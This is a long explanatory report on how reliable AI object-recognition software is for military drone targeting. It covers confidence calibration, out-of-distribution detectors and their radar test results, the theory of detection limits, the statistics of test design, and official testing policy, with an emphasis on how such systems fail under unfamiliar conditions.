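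A large model may be too slow to steer a drone but fast enough to help identify its target. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a vehicle 1 kilometre away, and the model takes two seconds per answer. The drone moves 40 metres between answers, which is too far for steering, but the model could still give about 25 answers on the way. A small detector could follow the vehicle while the large model checked what kind of vehicle it was. EconoTimes reports Vals AI's view that delays and limited onboard computing still made general models impractical for live targeting in November 2026. Running the model on a server instead requires a radio link, which jamming can cut.

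Reliability is a separate objection. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replies that they would then also be too unreliable to advise people on targets, since people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. Her argument is strongest when an officer takes only seconds to approve each detection, and weaker when someone has hours to check the work.

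Ranasinghe and colleagues propose using large models to label training footage. The large model labels the objects in new video, and a small detector that runs on the drone learns from those labels. This could speed up the slowest parts of an update, but the detector would also learn the large model's mistakes. If the large model labels tanks in heavy rain as boats, training on more rainy video will only teach the detector the same error, unless a person corrects the labels first.

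## Do confidence scores warn that an input is unfamiliar?

Ordinary confidence scores don't reliably warn that an input is unfamiliar. Misnaming an unfamiliar vehicle would do less harm if the wrong name came with a low score, because a person could then check it. Researchers have built separate detectors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. These can work very well on inputs that look nothing like the training data, but they are much less dependable at spotting a new type of tank among known types. In one radar test, a widely used detector separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well, but did slightly worse than chance when the researchers swapped the two groups.

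### What the score compares

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class. The softmax formula turns these outputs into scores that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the output for class k. Suppose an image gets outputs of 8 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car". The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence in "tank" is 2,981 / 2,991, or 99.7%.

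The confidence score depends only on the differences between the outputs. Outputs of 3, −3 and −4 also give 99.7%, although every class scores five points lower. The score therefore measures how much better "tank" fits than "truck" or "car", not how well "tank" fits on its own. Xiao, Li and Wang (2024), in *OSAD*, point out that this way of scoring leaves no probability for unknown objects. If the image shows a ground robot, the known classes still share the whole 100%.

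### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Most image networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that these networks can become more confident the further an input lies from their training data.

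A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region its outputs follow a linear formula, z = Vx + a, where x is the list of pixel values. If every pixel is multiplied by a growing factor α, the input eventually stays in one region. The outputs are then αVx + a, and the gaps between them grow linearly with α. Doubling the outputs in the example from (8, 2, 1) to (16, 4, 2) raises the confidence from 99.7% to 99.9993%. The implied chance of error falls from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 140,000, although the network has learned nothing new about such inputs. For almost any starting image, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows.

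Real images can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, a limit that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes. The theorem shows that nothing in the network's design forces confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, but experiments are needed to measure how often real images produce false confidence.

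### Calibration before and after a shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Engineers measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (N_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

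N_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. The simplest remedy it tested was temperature scaling, which divides every output by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the outputs (8, 2, 1) give a confidence of 92.6% instead of 99.7%. Engineers choose the T that best fits labelled images held back from training. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

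Confidence that matches accuracy on one set of images may not match it on another. Suppose a network gives 1,000 peacetime images a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 of them right. At the front, it gives another 1,000 images the same confidence, but half of them show vehicles under nets. If it gets 450 of the 500 familiar vehicles and 250 of the 500 netted ones right, only 70% of its answers are correct. Adjusting the score cannot fix it for both groups, because they have the same score. Calibration can also fail when tanks become more or less common than in training, even if every tank looks the same as it did then.

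In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with a car's radar. They trained networks to recognise seven kinds of object, including cars, pedestrians and stop signs, in one outdoor scene. They then tested the networks on a new drive through that scene and on a second scene with a different layout and some different models of car and bicycle. Accuracy fell from 82% in the first scene to 59% in the second. The table shows the calibration error with several adjustments, all fitted in the original scene.

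| Adjustment | Calibration error, original scene | Calibration error, new scene | Average confidence of wrong answers, new scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 0.74 |
| Sorting scores into bins (I-Max) | 0.011 | 0.155 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process scaling | 0.019 | 0.134 | 0.62 |

The better adjustments halved the error in the new scene, so they were worth making. But a developer who checked I-Max only in the original scene would have seen an error of 0.011, with no warning that the error in the new scene would be 14 times as large. The Air Force program that was 90% confident and 25% accurate would have had an error of about 0.65, if the 90% was an average. Patel and colleagues also showed the networks five kinds of object missing from training, such as sandbags and concrete blocks, and the unadjusted networks still gave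 very high confidence.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration also worsened under distribution shift.

### How OOD detectors work

An OOD detector gives each image a familiarity score and rejects images that score below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest softmax score as the familiarity score. It works with any trained classifier and adds almost no computation, but it has all the weaknesses described above.

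A variant applies a high temperature first, such as T = 100. With K classes and an average output of z̄, the top score is then roughly

(1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T).

Using the high temperature ranks images by how far the top output is above the average output. Ordinary softmax gives both (8, 2, 1) and (16, 4, 2) a score just below 100%, whereas the high temperature separates them because their top outputs are 4.3 and 8.7 above their averages. It still can't distinguish (8, 2, 1) from (3, −3, −4), whose top output is also 4.3 above its average.

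Energy scores can warn that an input is unfamiliar. They use log Σ_j exp(z_j), where the z_j are the classifier's outputs before softmax, so they keep the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards. For example, (8, 2, 1) and (3, −3, −4) give the same softmax probabilities, but the formula gives 8.0 for the first and 3.0 for the second. Unfamiliar images often get a lower level, but this isn't guaranteed because ordinary training doesn't control the level directly. Adding 5 to every output leaves the training error unchanged.

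Other detectors look at the layer before the outputs, where the network represents each image as a list of features, f. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average features μ_k of each class and a matrix S that describes how features vary within classes. It then measures

d_k² = (f − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_k)

and uses the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the normal variation means that a difference counts for less if known vehicles often differ in the same way. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume that each class forms a neat cloud. It scales every list of features to length 1, finds the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image, and rejects the new image if that distance exceeds a limit. A typical limit is the distance that 99% of the training images stay within.

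An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. If they disagree about an image, their average confidence falls. However, an ensemble of five needs about five times the computing of one network, and networks trained on the same pictures can share a mistake. If all five learned to recognize a T-72 by the grass under it, they may all label a truck on similar grass "T-72".

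The last approach, called outlier exposure, changes the training. Developers add pictures of other things and train the network to give every class the same score on them. The quantity to minimise is

error on known vehicles + λ × distance from equal scores on outliers,

where λ sets how much the outliers count. This teaches the network what low confidence should look like, at least for the outliers the developers chose.

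### Two measures of a detector

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give unknown images higher familiarity scores than known ones.

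Like mAP, AUROC averages over many thresholds. The false-accept rate at 95% uses a single threshold, set so that the filter accepts 95% of known inputs, and measures the share of unknown inputs it also accepts. A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor false-accept rate. In one of the radar tests below, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 accepted 55% of the unknown vehicles.

### Radar tests with unknown vehicles

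Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a small network on five of MSTAR's ten vehicle types, with a quarter of the usual training images, and treated the other five as unknown. The known types were the 2S1 howitzer, the BMP-2 and three wheeled vehicles. They then swapped the groups and trained on the T-62, the T-72, the bulldozer, the truck and the anti-aircraft gun. The table includes OpenMax, which uses the distance from each known class's centre to add an "unknown" class to softmax, and a new version of the Mahalanobis method that compares differences between pairs of images.

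| Detector | AUROC, first split | Unknowns accepted, first split | AUROC, swapped | Unknowns accepted, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 0.91 | 32% | 0.45 | 94% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.88 | 55% | 0.63 | 95% |
| OpenMax | 0.74 | 59% | 0.62 | 93% |
| Mahalanobis on differences | 0.87 | 25% | 0.63 | 86% |

The Mahalanobis filter would have seemed useful if tested only on the first split, but after the swap it accepted almost as many unknown vehicles as known ones. The new version did better but still accepted 86% of the unknowns. A plain softmax threshold also worked fairly well on one split and badly on the other, although the best threshold hardly changed.

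Lee and Kim don't explain why the second split was so much harder. Perhaps telling three similar wheeled vehicles apart forces a network to learn fine detail that it doesn't need to tell a bulldozer from a truck. A network that has learned only coarse differences may represent an unknown personnel carrier much as it represents a tank. Even the better scores may overstate how well a detector would work in the field, because it might have flagged unfamiliar grass under some MSTAR vehicles instead of the vehicles themselves.

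The nearest-neighbour method also did worse with fewer training images. In the first split, its AUROC was 0.95 with all 1,784 images and 0.60 with 90. An army with few pictures of enemy vehicles is therefore likely to have a worse filter as well as a worse classifier.

Inkawhich (2023), working at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, studied this shortage of pictures in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. He first trained a network without labels on about 100,000 radar chips, 90% of them showing ships. He then taught it seven MSTAR target types from 25 labelled chips each, and used the ship collection again as examples of outliers. The table gives the AUROC of a high-temperature softmax detector.

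| Unknown input | Ordinary training | With sample outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other three MSTAR types | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 0.21 | 0.995 |

Without the outliers, the network gave random noise a higher score than a known vehicle in 79% of comparisons. The theorem by Hein and colleagues describes this kind of false confidence, and outlier exposure almost eliminated it. But using ships as outliers improved detection of the withheld MSTAR vehicles by only two points. With five labelled chips per type instead of 25, the AUROC for those vehicles was just 0.67.

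Some unknowns are therefore much harder to detect than others. A car among tanks is fairly easy, at least if the training included suitable outliers. An unknown armoured vehicle is harder, and a new variant of a known tank is probably harder still, though neither study tested one. It also isn't clear what a filter should do with a variant. It should accept a T-72 with extra fuel drums, because "T-72" is still the right answer, and reject a T-80, but the two changes may look equally small in a radar image.

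The simulated vehicles were also easier to detect as unfamiliar on roads than on grass. Every known vehicle was on grass, so the detector was probably responding partly to the road.

### Unfamiliar images with the right answer

A filter has to reject unknown vehicles, but it should accept known vehicles in new conditions if the network can still identify them. Inkawhich trained a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and found that known vehicles seen at 30 degrees got scores about as low as unknown vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the unknown vehicles would also have rejected most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees, and a more lenient threshold would have let many unknown vehicles through.

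In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tested whether unfamiliar images are the ones that networks get wrong. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images with heavy random noise, then applied the nearest-neighbour method to other sets of images of the same vehicles. The table shows two of the copies, A and D.

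| Test images | A: flagged as unfamiliar | A: named correctly | D: flagged as unfamiliar | D: named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, without the noise | 66% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Real, similar angles | 30% | 69% | 32% | 87% |
| Real, about 30 degrees | 88% | 26% | 96% | 81% |

The network had trained only on noisy simulated images, so clean ones were unfamiliar, but they were still easy to identify. At 30 degrees, the detector flagged nearly all the images as unfamiliar for both networks, but network A was usually wrong and network D was usually right. That set has only 114 images, of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this detector can't replace measuring accuracy.

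The flags did give some indication of which images the network would get wrong. Among the real images at similar angles, network D named 92% of the unflagged ones correctly and 78% of the flagged ones. Rejecting every flagged image would have prevented 96 of its 172 errors but discarded 336 correct answers. That may be acceptable if an analyst can review the rejected images, but not for a drone with no radio link.

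### Objects that the detector never boxes

All these tests used image chips already centred on a vehicle. A detector that searches a whole scene can also miss an unknown object, because it has learned to treat anything unlabelled as background. It then draws no box around the object, so no confidence threshold can flag it.

Open-set detectors try to find unknown objects and label them "unknown". Xiao and colleagues built one, OSAD, for aircraft in images from a Chinese radar satellite, with five known types and up to three unknown ones. OSAD trains the part of the network that proposes boxes to score how well a box fits an object, whatever the object's class. It then uses high-scoring boxes that overlap no labelled aircraft as examples of possible unknowns. OSAD also trains the features of each known type to cluster around an average, and it labels an aircraft "unknown" if its features lie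 too far from every average.

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, had an average precision of 0 for unknown aircraft in every test, as expected of a detector with no "unknown" label. OSAD's best result was 18.4, on the same 0 to 100 scale as mAP. In that test, OSAD misnamed 64 unknown aircraft as known types, compared with 108 for Faster R-CNN, and the two did equally well on known aircraft. OSAD scored only 12.0 on another test with the same three unknown types but a different mix of images, so neither figure would hold in a new area. Misnaming 41% fewer unknown aircraft is useful, but in a wide search OSAD would probably still fail to label most unknown objects as unknown.

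### Checking the picture instead of the object

Fog, blur and noise need a different kind of warning. If thick smoke covers the scene, a detector may report nothing, and an operator can't tell whether there are no tanks or the camera can't see them. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a small network that estimates image quality from the detector's internal features.

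They took pairs of unrelated photographs and damaged both in the same way, for example with the same blur followed by the same noise. Training pulled the features of each pair together and pushed apart those of pictures with different damage. Since the paired pictures had nothing else in common, the extra network learned to represent the damage and largely ignore the content. The warning score is the distance between a new picture's features, z, and the average for clean pictures, μ:

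S = 1 − z · μ

On everyday photographs with artificial damage, this score separated clean from damaged pictures with an AUROC of 0.89 for the mildest damage and 0.97 for the worst. The best measure based on the detector's own confidence reached only 0.78 on the worst. Without retraining, the method also worked on a collection of drone video, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. It did less well on real weather, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.97 across three collections of driving images with snow, fog or rain. Adding simulated weather to the training improved these results.

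Becker and colleagues' score can help in deciding what to do next, such as taking another picture or switching to a thermal camera. They don't claim that it predicts whether a particular answer is right, since a detector can often find a car in a slightly blurred picture. The score also isn't designed to detect unknown objects, so it wouldn't flag a turtle tank photographed on a clear day. A new camera may need a new threshold.

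### What a filter costs in use

Suppose one target in five is of an unknown type, and a filter accepts 95% of known targets and 40% of unknown ones. Out of 1,000 targets, it accepts 760 of the 800 known ones and 80 of the 200 unknown ones. All 80 unknown targets are mislabeled because the classifier has no correct label for them. These errors make up 9.5% of the 840 accepted labels. If the classifier also mislabels 5% of the accepted known targets, that adds 38 errors and raises the share of wrong labels to 14%.

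The table covers other mixes and filters, and shows the share of accepted labels that are certainly wrong. Every filter accepts 95% of known targets. The 94% column corresponds to the Mahalanobis detector after the swap.

| Unknown targets | No filter | Filter accepts 5% of unknowns | Accepts 40% | Accepts 94% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 1.3% | 9.5% | 19.8% |
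| 1 in 2 | 50% | 5.0% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

The filter in the main example halves the share of labels that are certain to be wrong, but someone has to look at 160 rejected targets, 40 of which the classifier might have named correctly. That seems reasonable when people are available. But engineers set the 95% acceptance rate for known targets on familiar images. If half the known vehicles now stand under nets and the filter accepts only 50% of those, it will accept 580 known targets instead of 760. The number of rejected targets grows from 160 to 340, and the share of accepted labels that are certain to be wrong rises to 12% because the filter accepts fewer known targets.

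Video makes the choice of rule more important. If a filter accepts an unknown vehicle in 40% of frames and the frames are independent, it has a 99% chance of accepting the vehicle at least once in ten frames. A system that acts on the first accepted frame would therefore almost always act on the unknown vehicle within ten frames. Requiring acceptance in at least eight of the ten would cut the chance to about 1%. The reduction would be smaller with real video, because its frames are similar rather than independent.

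### Can a detector cover every possible unknown?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in general, no amount of training data can guarantee that a detector trained only on known classes will work whatever the unknowns turn out to be. This is easiest to see when known and unknown objects can produce the same image, but the proofs also cover some cases in which they never do.

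More careful training can't remove the problem. Suppose the training set shows a T-72 from every side except one. In one possible war, the pictures that look like the missing side show T-72s. In another, they show an unknown tank that happens to look the same. A detector trained on this set will treat the pictures the same way in both wars, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Detection becomes learnable under extra conditions, such as when the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. This fits the radar results, where noise and digits were easy to detect but other armoured vehicles were hard. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different algorithms.

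Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the theory is more pessimistic than experience with detectors warrants. Much of the pessimism comes from requiring uniform learnability, which roughly means that one fixed amount of data must be enough for every case. If the amount can vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. This improves the theory, but it is of limited help to a developer who can't tell in advance how much data the next unknown vehicle will require.

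A more practical reply is that an army only needs to detect the unknown objects it is likely to meet. Many of these are predictable, such as tractors, ambulances, civilian cars and the tanks of neighbouring countries. Developers can photograph them and either use the images as outliers in training or give the objects classes of their own. Ship images used as outliers helped only slightly in detecting the withheld MSTAR vehicles, which suggests that the outliers should include land vehicles that resemble the targets.

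The turtle tank wouldn't have been on such a list in 2021. A detector might still have flagged it, unless its features were close to a truck's.

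## What can testing show about a war that has not happened?

A test score estimates how accurate software is under the conditions the testers sampled. Testing more images from those conditions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't extend it to other conditions. Testers can learn more about a future war by keeping whole places, vehicles and seasons out of the training data, then measuring how far accuracy falls on them. They can't sample changes that no enemy has made yet, so some errors will appear only in combat, where they are hard to notice.

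### More combinations than anyone can photograph

Suppose an army wants software that recognises 20 types of vehicle, each in five configurations, such as with and without fuel drums. The army wants to test 72 headings (one every five degrees), four depression angles, five kinds of scene and four kinds of weather. That makes 576,000 combinations. Adding distance and season, with four settings each, would raise the total to 9.2 million.

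The MSTAR programme faced this problem in the 1990s. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explain that its designers meant the extended operating conditions to reflect real battlefields, and that software which compares new images with measured ones can handle only the situations in its reference collection. MSTAR's system therefore stored 3D models of the vehicles and predicted, during recognition, what each would look like to the radar. In *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016) say this approach avoids the "combinatorial explosion" of appearances but makes the system more complex.

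Predicted images don't remove the need for testing, because someone still has to check them against real vehicles. Dudgeon's 1998 Lincoln Laboratory report, *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, lists details that change a vehicle's radar image, including open hatches, toolboxes, shovels, tow cables and the canvas on a truck. Backgrounds vary even more. Dudgeon warns that running software over a large data set may reveal little about situations the data set doesn't include.

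### Why testing one change at a time misses combinations

Testers can't cover every combination of conditions, so they have to choose which ones to test. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001), a US Air Force master's thesis, describes the common practice of the time. Testers began with a baseline, such as a T-72 on grass with its turret forward. They changed one condition, collected images, and restored the baseline before changing the next. As a result, they seldom if ever tested complex combinations.

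Suppose a detector finds 95% of tanks in clear view, 85% of those under nets and 80% of those in haze. If the two losses simply add, it should find 70% of tanks under nets in haze. Logistic regression, which Higdon recommends, instead adds the effects on a scale of log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share found. This keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%, and here it gives 54%. Both figures are predictions rather than measurements, and the true figure could be 10% if the net hides the outline and the haze hides everything else the detector relies on.

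Higdon's remedy is a factorial design, which deliberately tests combinations of factors. Three factors that are each either present or absent give eight combinations. Testing one change at a time covers four of them, the baseline and the three single changes. A "half-fraction" also covers four, but these can be the baseline and the three pairs of changes, including nets in haze. With a half-fraction, testers can't separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of the other two, so they need all eight combinations if they suspect such joint effects.

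Higdon compared these methods on simulated scores with effects he chose himself. His results are evidence of how well the methods recover known effects, not of how much accuracy real software loses.

### What 300 correct answers prove

If software has an error rate e and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Testers usually reject error rates that would make a perfect run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of e ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no errors, testers can therefore reject error rates above about 1%. With one error in 300 trials the limit is 1.6%, and with two it is 2.1%. Rejecting error rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no errors.

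The more familiar formula, which Higdon gives for detection rates, puts the margin of error at about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test images. It fails when a is 100%, because the margin is then zero however few images the testers used.

The 1% limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the software always fails on vehicles under nets, but only one test image in 200 shows a net. It would have a 22% chance of making no errors on 300 images. If half the vehicles at the front had nets, its error rate there would be at least 50%. Testers could avoid this by running 300 trials for every combination of conditions, but 576,000 combinations would take 173 million images.

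Testers commonly report false alarms per unit of area because, as Dudgeon notes, it is often hard to say how many separate chances a detector had to raise one. The rule of three still applies if false alarms occur independently. A search of 300 square kilometres that produces no false alarms supports a rate below one per 100 square kilometres, but only for the kind of terrain searched.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

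The rule of three also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 300 images show ten tanks, with 30 images of each, and the software classifies either all 30 images of a tank correctly or all 30 incorrectly. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and a perfect run supports only the claim that the error rate is below 26%.

Near-copies do more harm when they appear in both the training and test images, as they probably do in ATRNet-STAR's standard split, which is random. Views from neighbouring headings cause the same problem, so Shaya avoided new random splits.

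If 90% of the test images have near-copies in the training data, and the software gets 99% of those right but only 60% of the rest, it will score about 95%. Adding more test images from the same split will narrow the margin of error around that score, but the army mainly needs to know how accurate the software is on images without near-copies, which in this example is 60%.

### Can theory fill the gaps?

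Engineers have tried to calculate performance where they can't measure it. Dudgeon reviews models that describe targets and backgrounds with probability distributions and derive error rates from them. These models often assume bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Real distributions tend to produce extreme values more often, so the models can underestimate false alarms. For example, a threshold four standard deviations above the background average gives one false alarm in about 32,000 background samples under a Gaussian distribution, but one in about 570 under a Laplace distribution with the same average and standard deviation but thicker tails.

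The Ben-David bound, named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, doesn't assume any particular shape. It applies to two-class problems such as "tank or no tank". Let p be the distribution of training data and q the distribution in use, and let e_p(h) and e_q(h) be the error rates of a network h under each. Then

e_q(h) ≤ e_p(h) + D(p, q) + λ.

The error in use is at most the sum of the error under training conditions, a distance D between the two sets of conditions, and the error λ of the best joint model. Two networks of the same design may disagree with each other more often under p than under q, or less often. D is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce. The best joint model, h\*, is the network with the lowest total error under p and q, and λ is that total.

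In use, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in use is at most D higher than under training conditions. Under training conditions, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding D and the error rate of h\* in use to that sum gives the bound.

An ordinary test measures only the first term. If that is 2%, D is 30% and λ is 5%, the error in use could be as high as 37%. Estimating D requires images from the war, but not labels, so an army could begin once its drones had filmed the front. Estimating λ also requires labels, and λ can be large even when the images look familiar. For example, if half the tanks on a battlefield are wrecks that look like working tanks, no network can classify both correctly.

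The bound is of little use for certifying a modern network. A flexible design usually includes a pair of networks that agree on every summer image and disagree on every snowy one. D is then close to 100%, so the bound allows any error rate.

### Holding back whole places and vehicles

In a better test, testers choose which conditions the software won't have seen in training. To learn how it copes with a new place, they leave out every image from some scenes, and they can do the same with individual vehicles, distances or seasons. The scores are often far lower than those from random splits, as with the infrared detector whose score fell from 99.6 to 37.7 at a distance it hadn't trained on. Testers can hold back one factor at a time to help identify what caused a drop, or several together to make the test more realistic.

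The choice of what to hold back can greatly change the result. In Shaya's experiment with incomplete libraries, average accuracy on the missing vehicle types was 28.7% at a gap of 30 degrees. Changing the random seeds moved this average by only about one point, but single runs ranged from 18.5% to 40.5%, mainly because different sets of ten types were missing. A developer who tried only one selection, even with several seeds, would have been much too sure of the answer. Testers should therefore report the range across held-back groups as well as the average.

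The number of scenes that testers hold back also limits what a test can prove. If software passes in all five held-back scenes, it could still fail in up to 45% of similar scenes, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 scenes without a failure. Both figures assume that the scenes are a random sample of the places where the army will fight, and no one can draw that sample in advance.

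### Controls and secret test sets

Shaya recommends that every paper on radar recognition publish more than its main score, including the accuracy with only the background visible, the accuracy with only the vehicle visible, and the size of the mask. If vehicles aren't centred, the paper should also include a control for their position. For any result about viewing angle, it should report the gap to the nearest training angle and whether the amount of training data stayed fixed.

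The two main controls need only two more training runs per setting, and they revealed the dependence on grass and soil without any images from a new place. But they detect only the shortcuts a tester thinks to isolate. For example, no mask can separate a tank from its engine heat.

Developers never see a sequestered test set. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf criticise MSTAR evaluations as unrealistic because everyone knows the test images in advance, so researchers can keep whichever method happens to suit them. Luck alone probably adds little to the score. By a rough calculation, if 100 networks each had a true accuracy of 98% and made independent errors on MSTAR's 3,203 test images, the best would score about 98.6%. The greater danger is that researchers spend years refining methods that exploit a peculiarity of the collection.

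The MSTAR programme supplemented developers' own tests with three years of regular independent evaluations, described in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999). These evaluations also led the programme to study how to assess "extensibility", roughly how well software works beyond its training conditions, and "scalability", roughly how well it copes as the problem grows. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* proposes standard packages that state which operating conditions they cover and include separate images for development and self-testing.

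Keeping test images secret doesn't make them more varied. If they show the same vehicles on the same grass as the training images, the software can still succeed by recognising the grass.

### Deferring when the reference images are too far away

Shaya also proposes a rule for use in the field. The system compares the depression angle of each new image with that of the nearest reference image for every candidate vehicle type, and passes the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The rule doesn't require a better network, because the radar's depression angle is normally known.

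The rule should work well when no type has reference images near the test angle, because the system would then defer on everything. Shaya's results show a harder case, in which only some types lack those images. At the largest gap, the network labeled 89.5% of the missing types' images as a type that did have reference images at the test angle. A system that checked only the type it had named would find no gap and accept all those wrong labels. It would defer on the other 10.5%, although most of those labels were correct, since the network's accuracy on the missing types was 9.0%.

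Checking every candidate type, as Shaya suggests, avoids this. But if any of the ten missing types might be present, the system must defer to analysts on every image at that angle, including those of well-covered types. The rule is practical only if analysts have time to review all these images or if other intelligence can rule out the missing types. Shaya has not tested the rule. It also checks only for unfamiliar angles, so it would accept a turtle tank seen from a familiar one.

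### What official bodies ask for

US policy requires realistic tests but doesn't specify how much proof they must provide. The National Academies quote the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, under which the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons that office oversees have met testing standards "in realistic operational conditions". The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that developers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure, which could mean running 300 trials or 300,000.

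The National Academies expect images held back from training to expose some problems during development, and tests under operational conditions to expose others. They warn that many shifts are gradual, such as dirt building up on a sensor, and that even a sensor software update can change the data. A model that passed its tests may therefore need retesting after a routine camera update.

The National Academies suggest monitors that check a model while it runs and respond if its performance drops. Testers would make the model fail on purpose and see whether the monitor detected the failure. The proposal is mainly meant for deliberate attacks, but testers could do the same with snow or dust.

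The research organisation RAND recommends measuring how quickly training data goes out of date. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied software that detects network intrusions and malware. They propose tests on segments of a data set to estimate a "decay rate", which can then be used to estimate a model's likely shelf life before it needs complete retraining. An ATR developer could train on drone footage from January and test on each later month. If accuracy began at 90% and fell by two points a month, and the army required 80%, the shelf life would be five months. The estimate would hold only while the enemy kept changing at the same pace, and a new kind of armour could push accuracy below 80% within a week.

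More recent proposals put more weight on learning from use. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that the US Air Force place AI engineers in its units. The engineers would build tools with the people who use them, look for misuse and unexpected behaviour, and report problems through the existing safety system. This approach is compatible with Shaya's recommendations, which would improve the evidence available before fielding, since an engineer in a unit could use the published angle gaps to decide which missions to avoid.

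### Field early or prove first?

The case for fielding early is that peacetime tests can't reproduce a war, so complete proof that a system works will never come. Fielding a system also produces the images that developers lack. Sweeney argues for starting where the stakes are low. For example, nobody should try out a new fuel-planning tool on a flight across an ocean.

Most of his examples are tasks such as scheduling and planning, in which people can usually find and correct a mistake. A weapon that acts on a wrong label may kill someone before anyone learns of the error. Conditions are also likely to differ most from the training data at the start of a war, so software fielded then would make many of its errors before developers could respond.

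An army can reasonably demand proof before a war that target recognition software works under a stated list of conditions. It could approve the software for uncovered vehicles on open ground in clear weather, at tested angles and distances, and require a human check in all other conditions. Factorial tests would help it decide which conditions to approve. Keeping the software within those conditions is harder, because it can read an angle from the sensor but may not detect that a vehicle is of a new type.

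Fielding software early is easier to defend if it only advises analysts. At first, it could even label live video without showing them the results, so that engineers could compare its labels with the analysts' labels. This would test the software on the real front without influencing a strike, though it wouldn't reveal errors that the software and the analysts share.

### How would anyone notice the errors?

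An audit can detect a large drop in the accuracy of reported targets with little work. Suppose software is normally right about 90% of its reports, and analysts check 50 reports chosen at random each day. They raise an alarm if ten or more are wrong. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm on a given day is 2.5%. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the chance is 96%. The analysts must be able to establish what each target was, which is difficult if it is hidden under nets or has already been struck. They also shouldn't see the software's label first, since it may influence them.

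Missed targets take far more work to find. If one frame in 2,000 contains a tank that the software failed to report, an analyst has to search about 20,000 frames to find ten such tanks. A second source can reduce the effort. If a radar or a ground patrol finds 40 vehicles in an area the drone's camera also covered, and the software reported 24 of them, its recall was about 60%. The estimate will be too high if both sources mostly find vehicles in the open.

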